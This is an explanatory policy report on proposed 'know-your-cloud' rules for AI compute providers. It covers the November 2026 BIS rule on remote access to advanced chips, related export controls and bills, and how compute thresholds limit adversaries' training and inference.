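# Know-your-cloud requirements: restricting AI systems to secure data centres, and the effect on adversary access

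## What a know-your-cloud requirement is and whom it is meant to stop

A know-your-cloud requirement is a proposed rule for cloud providers that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). It would make them verify who runs an AI system on their hardware and where, and let the most capable systems run only in data centres with a security certificate. The aim is to keep advanced AI away from adversaries, meaning states that the government making the rule does not want to have it, and companies or groups acting for those states. Most of the debate so far is American, and the adversary in it is usually China.

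The phrase "know-your-cloud requirement" has no traceable author, and no law or published proposal seems to use it. It is a label for ideas that different people proposed separately. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that cloud providers already ran "Know Your Customer" services against misuse of their platforms, and suggested extending them to misuse of AI. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government introduce such a scheme. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for government approval of the most capable ("frontier") models, comes closer to combining these ideas. It asks for stronger or at least active enforcement of reporting on where large data centres are, and mentions site inspections and customer checks by cloud providers as further steps. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier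 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed using access to advanced chips as an incentive for countries to join international AI institutions.

Part of the idea is now US law, but no law yet combines all its parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

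### Why a model needs both weights and chips

Suppose a US developer has trained a chat model and wants to serve it to customers in Southeast Asia. To be near them, it rents chips in a Malaysian data centre owned by a neocloud, one of the newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips.

The developer essentially has to send a file to Malaysia. The file holds the model weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. To train a model, many chips process a vast body of data and adjust these numbers to improve the model's predictions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of development that takes the most computing power. Later refinements typically take much less.

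The developer wants the Malaysian chips for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular model has to produce an enormous number of them. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most AI computing already went to inference, and they cited an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

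Running an AI model takes both its weights and suitable chips, so someone who copies the weights still needs chips, and someone who has only chips must train a model or find one elsewhere. Weights and chips need different kinds of protection, and Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for governing computing power on this difference. Trained models are easy to share, and a thief's copy leaves the owner's copy intact. Chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a government can count them, track them and keep them from particular buyers.

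Cloud customers use chips without possessing them. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* describes cloud computing as a form of access in which customers specify workloads and the provider carries them out. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out that, for a regulator, rental has an advantage over a sale because the provider grants access only from moment to moment, can meter each customer's use through ordinary billing, and can shut off access at any time.

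For the developer, though, renting puts its weights on machines another company controls. *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a technical post from the chip vendor NVIDIA, describes distrust among three parties. The model's owner cannot be sure that the machine's administrator won't copy the weights, the administrator cannot be sure that the customer's software is harmless, and people who send in their data have reason to doubt both the owner and the administrator.

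### Checking the customer, the location and the site

The Malaysian provider confirms that the developer is the company it claims to be, and finds out who owns it and what it wants the chips for. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which Egan and Heim trace to the banking sector.

A KYC check on its own does not assess the cloud provider. The US Commerce Department proposed such checks in January 2024. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and take steps to identify the beneficial owners behind each account. They would also have had to report foreign customers' large training runs, including details of the customers' own cybersecurity practices. All of this information concerns the customer. The developer in the example, a legitimate company, would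 pass easily, but the check would not show whether the cloud provider's staff could steal its weights.

The location check has to cover the chips and the model separately, because chips can be trucked out of the building, and the model's weights can be sent out over a network while the chips stay in place. So the provider has to show that the chips are in the Malaysian data centre it named, and that the developer's model runs on those chips and nowhere else. One tool for this is attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the chip and the software it is running. In the design NVIDIA describes, a key service releases the model's decryption key only after attestation has verified the machine's integrity. Attestation does not, by itself, establish which country the machine is in.

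The tools are also at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, proposed by the company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

For the site check, an assessor asks whether the building, its networks and its staff procedures would withstand an attack. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from SL1 (enough against amateurs) to SL5 (enough against the most capable states), and its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for the top of that scale. ETSI, a European standards body, has a broader specification. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the specification bans remote access to the most privileged accounts and calls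 for isolation between customers who share AI chips.

The restriction comes from the site check. If the Malaysian building has no certificate, the developer may not run a covered model there, even if the developer is respectable and the address is accurate. But the other checks are still needed, because a certificate protects little if a second copy of the model is running in an uncertified hall next door, or if the company renting the chips is a front for somebody else.

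### The adversaries and their routes to advanced AI

US officials worry most about Chinese companies using the cloud to rent chips they are not allowed to buy. When the Commerce Department proposed its know-your-customer (KYC) rules in 2024, Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want accessing our cloud", according to GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*.

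There are real cases behind the worry. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) cites press reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. That is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but, Tan estimates, orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

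In May 2026, Tan called these rentals perfectly legal. The November rule changes that for large ones. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing chip controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule targets companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing firm is therefore a restricted-country company, even if all its staff live in Singapore.

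A foreign intelligence service that breaks into the Malaysian data centre never applies to become a customer, so KYC checks will not catch it. RAND designs against this kind of attacker, and the Atlantic Council reports that state hackers continue to target cloud systems.

Between them, such adversaries have eight ways to get advanced AI:

- They can rent chips from a cloud provider, at home or abroad, and train or run their own models over the network.
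- They can steal a developer's weights and run the copy on whatever chips they have.
- They can open an account with a hosted model and put questions to it like any other user, under their own name or a borrowed one.
- They can distil a hosted model, which means collecting its outputs and training a model of their own on them to copy its abilities.
- They can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released for anyone to take.
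- They can buy chips where export rules permit it, and Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how new licensing reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.
- They can smuggle chips through a country that may lawfully receive them, the kind of diversion that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) gives as BIS's reason for new licence requirements on five countries.
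- They can make their own chips, and Tan reports that Beijing increasingly requires Chinese technology companies to use homegrown ones.

An adversary that rents, buys, smuggles or makes chips gets computing power but no model, while one that steals or downloads a model still needs chips to run it. A hosted account provides only a model's answers, and only while the account stays open. If the adversary also has chips to train on, it can use those answers to train a new model, a process called distillation.

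### What the cloud provider can do

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give cloud providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. They wanted providers to help enforce AI regulation in general, not only to keep AI from adversaries. That regulation included the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. One of their models is the airline, which keeps passenger records, verifies identities and denies boarding for specified violations.

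| Role | What the provider does | Check it serves | In the Malaysian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects premises, hardware and network | Site | Keeps intruders and other tenants away from the developer's weights |
| Record keeper | Stores data on customers and their use of chips | Customer, and location after the fact | Can show a regulator later who rented how much computing power, and when |
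| Verifier | Actively tests what customers claim | Customer and location | Confirms who the developer is, and that the chips are doing inference and not an undeclared training run |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Acts on the result of any check | Closes the account if the ownership papers prove false |

A cloud provider that keeps records mostly retains what its billing and technical systems already collect, while one that verifies must compare that data with what the customer declared. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible. They think providers can probably verify the identity of large customers and tell large-scale training from large-scale inference. They do not think a provider can currently confirm finer details, such as which data went into a training run, without looking at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which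 uses hardware to keep data and weights encrypted even in use, might one day let customers prove such details without exposing them.

They were least encouraging about security. In 2024 they judged that ordinary provider security, with reasonable effort from the customer, was probably sufficient against opportunistic attackers but not against well-resourced and persistent experts. Foreign intelligence services have such experts, so a know-your-cloud requirement adds a certificate rather than simply trusting the provider to keep its systems secure.

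Heim and colleagues define providers to include technology companies that run AI in their own data centres, so that a company can't escape the rule by calling its use internal. They leave out services that only offer access to a ready-made model, but note that the same roles could help if regulators wanted to cover those too.

Of the three checks, Heim and colleagues' scheme helps a good deal with the customer check but less with location, because it deliberately concentrates on the legal entities that own and operate data centres and much less on where the buildings stand. It also leaves most of the work to the provider. That is reasonable for identifying tenants, but awkward for establishing whether the provider's own building is secure or its own chips are still there, which somebody else has to check. *Certified Safe* would have inspectors do part of the work, and OPAQUE's manifest would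 have the hardware do part of it.

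## What the law already requires of chip sellers and data centres

Congress has not passed a law on who may rent AI chips, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates cloud access through its controls on the chips. It uses the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology that leave the United States. These regulations still apply to a chip after it arrives abroad, so BIS can require a Malaysian company to get permission before transferring an American chip to someone else. In November 2026, BIS extended this power to a Malaysian company that keeps the chip and only rents it out.

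### The rules before 2026

BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. The tighter rules, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and aimed to make it harder for China to modernise its military. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), sellers now needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world "to or for" a company from a restricted country. A Beijing firm, for example, could no longer buy them through its Singapore subsidiary without a licence.

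If a Malaysian company buys chips, keeps them in Malaysia and rents them to a Beijing firm, it is debatable whether the seller has exported them "for" the firm. The 2023 rule did not expressly settle the point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Chinese companies appeared to be free to rent chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, but much of the demand came from data centres that served Chinese customers over the network.

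The Commerce Department's proposal for KYC checks, which BIS's *Press Releases* page dates to 29 January 2024, would instead have placed the duty directly on cloud providers, regardless of who had sold them their chips. It does not appear to have become a binding rule, and Trump later revoked the executive order on AI that it was partly meant to carry out.

A year later, in its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS presented it as an exchange in which foreign companies that accepted certain safety and security measures would get access to advanced US models and large clusters of chips.

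The Diffusion Rule also covered advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule restricted the transfer of these weights to parties the US government did not trust and set security standards for storing and using them abroad. Developers could still publish open-weight models. Of all the US rules so far, this one came closest to requiring advanced models to run only in secure places.

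The AI Diffusion Rule never had any practical effect. BIS had delayed the compliance date to give companies time to study and comment on the requirements, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes the guidance BIS issued instead. BIS warned Americans against supporting certain kinds of AI training, even where a cloud provider stood between them and the customer, and against "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding relevant information. The guidance left the basic question about renting open for another eighteen months.

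### When a data centre's customers trigger a licence

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS announced it as the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

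The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or related servers, software and technology, to certain data centres outside the United States. The sender needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

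Whether section 744.24 covers a data centre depends on how much computing power it provides to customers from restricted countries, regardless of its size. The section does not cover a vast data centre with no such customers, or one that rents a few dozen chips to a Beijing firm.

A provider can't stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's access over several buildings. BIS adds up the access across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose networks let them work as a single pool. The link can be digital as well as physical. But a company that rents smaller amounts from several unconnected providers would apparently still stay below the threshold at each one.

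The seller has to know all this about its buyer's customers, and "knowledge" in the regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. A note to section 744.24 also requires sellers to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to produce it, so they can't protect themselves by not asking. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, which BIS says should stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

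### Chips that are already installed

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose the Malaysian neocloud bought 2,000 H100 chips for local customers, and the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing firm now asks to rent 1,000 of them. The neocloud would need BIS's permission, even though the chips would stay in their racks. BIS counts the change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", export lawyers' term for passing an item to a new user or use within one foreign country. WilmerHale adds that this requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

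A seller that ships without a licence must warn buyers about later changes of use, so that they can't claim they didn't know. It must also tell them to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to National Law Review.

Data centres that were already serving restricted-country companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. WilmerHale finds this part of the rule unclear because it applies to "significant" computing power without defining the word, although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. Tencent's deal with the Japanese cloud company would be far above that threshold. An operator that misses the deadline risks restrictions on future shipments, according to The Vanguard USA.

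BIS also announced a new reading of the phrase "for an entity" in an older provision, section 744.23. The phrase dates from 2023, and in BIS's view it has always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user is a restricted-country company using more than 50% of the computing power. Because the test depends on the customer's share, it could cover a small data centre that works mostly for one Beijing firm, even if the data centre is well below 12,000,000 TPP. BIS advises companies to report themselves if they have broken the requirement.

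### Models made for restricted-country companies

A Chinese company could get a model without renting chips itself, by paying a Singaporean developer to train one for it or by buying access to a finished one.

BIS tries to cover both arrangements. The new section again applies to computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company. Holland & Knight reports that, in the rule's preamble, BIS extends "for" to customers from other countries that train or take part in training models for such a company, or that provide models to it. The preamble uses the term "SI" models, for super intelligence, apparently the administration's current term for AI.

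This could affect the respectable US developer in the Malaysian data centre. If it sells access to its chat model to a company in Shenzhen, the Malaysian provider is arguably supplying computing power for that company. But the developer may have thousands of other customers, and the preamble does not make clear how many of the chips count towards the threshold. The count is easier for a firm training a model on commission, because the whole training run is for one client.

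The rule therefore goes further than a ban on Chinese tenants. To be safe, a provider has to ask customers who they are working for and, at least for large accounts, who will use the model afterwards.

### Five countries, and the exemptions

A separate requirement depends on where the chips are going, not on who the data centre's customers are. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A&O Shearman notes that the government may add other countries. BIS reviews each application on its merits, weighing how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement.

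Holland & Knight also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The 2023 rules already required licences for the Emirates, among other destinations.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier reports to BIS every month. The reports must name the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American neocloud could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The American firm would still need a licence under section 744.24 to serve restricted-country companies above the threshold.

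Section 744.24 has its own exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products, services or content. The exemption applies only if the system does nothing else and generates no new content, and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could keep renting a large cluster in Singapore to choose which products to show its customers, but could not use spare hours on that cluster to train a language model.

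Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. Their chips have never been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule's terms don't cover computing power rented from them. This is an odd gap in a rule about remote access, since a customer in Beijing can connect to a data centre in either Virginia or Malaysia. The 2024 proposal was aimed at this kind of access from abroad.

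Licences can be granted under all of these requirements. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, and its recent record on direct sales shows how much the outcome depends on who reviews them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted deliveries of its H200 to China. Still, an administration that wanted to permit large rentals could do so under the November rule without amending it.

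BIS can also put pressure on companies and governments abroad. The Commerce Department plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and says it could respond by restricting imports or by adding companies to its Entity List. Foreign firms on the list need special permission to receive US goods. A week after releasing the rule, the department added seven firms from the region to the list, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company.

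### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS the power to control exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip does not fit neatly into these categories, because the customer sends in a workload and gets back results while the chip stays where it is. BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

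BIS supported a bill to change this, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale thinks BIS is now claiming wider authority without that change in the law, and that it is unclear whether the existing statute supports every part of the rule.

BIS responds that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument has some merit, because export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with an item. If BIS can refuse a chip to a foreign weapons laboratory, it can plausibly refuse one to a data centre that will work for the laboratory's owner. BIS's authority over new shipments therefore looks fairly strong, since a physical chip crosses a border.

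The rule is harder to defend for chips that are already abroad. When the Malaysian neocloud takes on a new tenant, no chips move, and the claim that a "transfer" has happened rests entirely on BIS's definition. The 90-day requirement for existing services looks even harder to defend, because the use has not changed either, and WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

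National Law Review mocks the new reading of the 2023 rule as retroactive, saying BIS is presenting a new interpretation as if it had always applied. A provider that relied on BIS's published advice in 2024 has reason to complain. BIS could reply that the advice covered the rental service, while the 2023 rule covered shipping the chips. It could add that a seller who supplied a hall built for a single Chinese tenant knew whom the chips were for, though these arguments are stronger against the seller than against the data centre.

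This dispute matters because the legal basis for a know-your-cloud requirement limits what it can cover. A requirement based on export control reaches only data centres abroad that use chips under US jurisdiction. A law about remote access could regulate the rental of computing power itself.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, several chip bills had a good chance of becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on its version on 14 July and that the House passed its own on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The House version had no comparable chip provisions, so supporters have had to add them to the final text that leaders of the two chambers negotiate.

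Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with those talks, who say that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include three of the bills. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of them.

| Bill | What it would do | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
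| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to covered equipment if the use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy | Passed the House, but not yet law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | As introduced, give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences for China; as revised, also ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them | Reportedly agreed for the defence bill |
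| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking for some exported chips | Reportedly agreed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment | Reportedly agreed for the defence bill |

The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed the most. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes the original version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced by 42 votes to 2 in January. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before approving certain licences, and Congress could then block them with a joint resolution. The permanent ban on sales and remote access comes from the revised text that Lau and colleagues saw circulating in November.

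If the final bill keeps that ban, Congress will have settled part of the dispute over BIS's authority. BIS would no longer need to stretch its definition of a transfer to keep Chinese companies off the most advanced chips. But it would still lack the general power to license remote access that the Remote Access Security Act would give it. That gap would matter for less advanced chips and for customers from other countries.

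The defence bill still has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Congress has passed one every year for the past half century, which is the best reason to expect these measures to become law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

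### What the November rule leaves unchecked

The rule is strongest on identifying the customer. It covers the ultimate parent of a subsidiary and, where there is an intermediary, the company that will get the model. It also gives foreign data centres a good reason to cooperate, because one that refuses to answer questions may be unable to buy chips. The main gaps are US data centres and rentals below the threshold. The rule is also less specific than the 2024 proposal about what a provider must collect, since it requires only "sufficient information" about the checks that the data centre already makes.

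The rule does less to track where chips are. A seller must know which data centre its chips are going to, and the monthly reports on American companies in the five countries record a destination, but the rule doesn't require anyone to prove later that the chips are still there. The Chip Security Act would start to fill that gap, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

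The rule also depends on knowing what the chips are running, because its exemption for recommender systems makes sense only if someone can tell them from a language model in training. BIS relies on a report from the seller, who may never have seen the workload.

The rule does not cover the security of the site, and the law firms that have reviewed it describe no standard for a data centre's locks, networks or staff. In principle BIS could attach security conditions to individual licences, but these would not apply to a data centre that needs no licence. The Malaysian neocloud could comply fully with section 744.24, have no Chinese customers, and still be an easy target for a Chinese intelligence service that wanted to steal the US developer's weights.

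The 2026 rule removes the only control on the weights themselves. It formally repeals the 2025 Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for the weights of advanced closed models. It also ends a special authorisation for approved data centres, though BIS's general programme for validated end users remains. The US developer can send its weights to Malaysia without the licence that the Diffusion Rule would have required for some destinations. US policy has in this sense moved from one half of a know-your-cloud requirement, protecting models in foreign data centres, to the other, restricting who may rent the chips. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, and the 2026 rule leaves the protection of models to their owners.

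Other governments have partial rules of their own. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is closer to a site check than anything in the November rule, but the duty falls on the developer, and the Act does not provide for certifying data centres for this purpose or restrict whom cloud providers may serve. ETSI's specification covers data centres in more detail, but it is not binding unless a law or contract adopts it. The UK does not appear to have a comparable rule. Malaysia may soon have one that helps with the location check. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. An inspector could compare the two figures and question a data centre that had imported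 10,000 chips but drew only enough power for 2,000.

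## Deciding which chips, models and data centres are covered

A know-your-cloud requirement has to specify which customers a provider must check and which models may run only in certified data centres. The November 2026 rule sets a single threshold for customers, 12,000,000 TPP of computing power provided to restricted-country companies. It has no threshold for models, since it dropped the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

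### Five possible triggers

A legislator could attach either duty to any of five things.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the chip | The chipmaker, before sale | One figure per product, the same for every buyer | Catches a university's lone chip and misses weaker chips used together |
| Computing power one customer rents | The cloud provider, from its contracts | Known before any work starts, and applies to training and inference alike | A customer can split its order among providers |
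| Computing power used to train the model | The developer, and sometimes its provider | Roughly tracks ability, and is cheap to calculate | A provider cannot see training that happened elsewhere |
| Tested capability | The developer or government testers | Measures the danger itself | Results come late, and an adversary won't volunteer for tests |
| Size of the developer | Auditors and tax offices | Hard to hide, and spares small firms | Misses a small firm, or a thief, with a powerful model |

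Whatever trigger a regime uses, it needs a definition of an AI chip, or it would cover every office server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adopts the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to revise its first version of that definition because chips kept changing. Scher and Thiergart also worry that someone might one day pool consumer gaming chips for a large training run, and monitoring those chips would mean monitoring private households.

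The November rule uses the existing export categories. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them, but not the high-bandwidth memory used with them. The rule still covers a chip built into a foreign-made machine, however small the American share of that machine.

Developer size works better as a supplement to other criteria. California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The revenue threshold sensibly spares start-ups, but it does little against an adversary, because a front company can have almost no revenue.

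### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP (speed times bit length) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. A chipmaker therefore can't get a lower score by quoting a different number format.

An allowance of 12,000,000 TPP covers 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, close to the 760 in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a newsletter analysis of the rule. The same allowance covers only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

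To see what this allows, suppose a company rents 758 H100s for 90 days and gets 40% of their peak speed, since chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is:

758 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training at 8 bits could roughly double that. Either figure is small by frontier standards. These chips would need about four years to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024. They would need more than fifty years to perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that the research group Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025.

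The threshold is also well below the size of the clusters that frontier developers use. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power China can use for frontier training counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech was reportedly using in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount in a low-volume order without a licence.

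A company that stays under the threshold at one data centre can't train a frontier model from scratch quickly enough to be useful, but it can still train smaller models and refine existing ones.

### What the same chips can run

Inference needs far fewer chips than training. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a standard server holds eight, so one server has 640 gigabytes and two have 1,280. Two servers can therefore hold the model and some of the text it is processing. At 16 chips per copy, 758 chips could run 47 copies.

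How much text 47 copies can produce depends on the model and the software, so this estimate is rough. A model that uses all its parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, they produce about 37,000 tokens per second, or about 6.5 million answers a day at 500 tokens each. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and could produce more.

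A threshold that rules out frontier training still permits a lot of inference. ChinaTalk stresses that the threshold is low enough to cover large inference deployments too, which is true of commercial services. A chatbot with a hundred million daily users would need many times 758 chips, so a Chinese company couldn't run one from a single Malaysian data centre without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets computing power that companies could use for "training or running" advanced models. The uses it lists include cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation, so the government's stated worries are not mainly about popular chatbots. A hacking unit may need no more than 47 copies of a strong model running around the clock.

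To stop an adversary from running even one copy of this model on rented chips, BIS would have to lower the threshold below 16 H100s, or about 250,000 TPP. Providers would then have to investigate university groups and small software firms, and an adversary could still run a smaller model below the threshold. Controls on rented chips are therefore a poor way to stop inference once an adversary has a model. Keeping the weights from the adversary is more practical, and is the purpose of restricting some models to certified data centres.

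### How thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware improves more slowly, with computing power per dollar rising about 1.3-fold each year.

A threshold written in total processing performance (TPP) stays equally strict as hardware improves, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance, although the allowance becomes cheaper to fill. A threshold written as a number of chips would allow more computing power with every new generation.

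Better algorithms weaken both. If the threefold rate has held since Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, by November 2026 a developer could match that model with about a thirteenth of the computing. Our 758 H100s could then do it in about four months instead of four years. This is only an illustration, because efficiency estimates are uncertain and a company in a restricted country may not know the best methods. Still, a threshold that looks strict enough to block training of today's frontier models may let a company match those of two years ago.

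Whether that matters depends on what the regime is for. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which more computing still produces better models, so whoever has the largest clusters can stay ahead as long as everyone shares the efficiency gains. If the US government mainly wants American developers to keep their lead, it could leave the threshold unchanged for years. If it wants to deny China a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that ability takes less computing to achieve.

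The threshold can't keep falling forever, though. At a threefold improvement each year, a threshold that started at 758 H100s would have to drop to about nine after four years, barely more than one server, to block the same model. A compute threshold can therefore only delay access to any given capability, and BIS would do well to set dates for reviewing the number. The rule's comment period is an early opportunity for review, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and the way BIS counts towards it.

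### Adding up rentals across providers

Suppose the Malaysian neocloud rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Beijing firms. Together the firms rent 1,000 chips, well above the threshold, but each firm is well below it. WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as applying to access by restricted-country "companies", which suggests adding the firms' chips together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as access provided to "a" restricted-country company, which could mean that the threshold applies to each firm separately.

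Adding them together is safer, because firms that look unrelated may be working for the same client. But it would penalise providers with many small, low-risk customers. BIS should settle this in the final rule.

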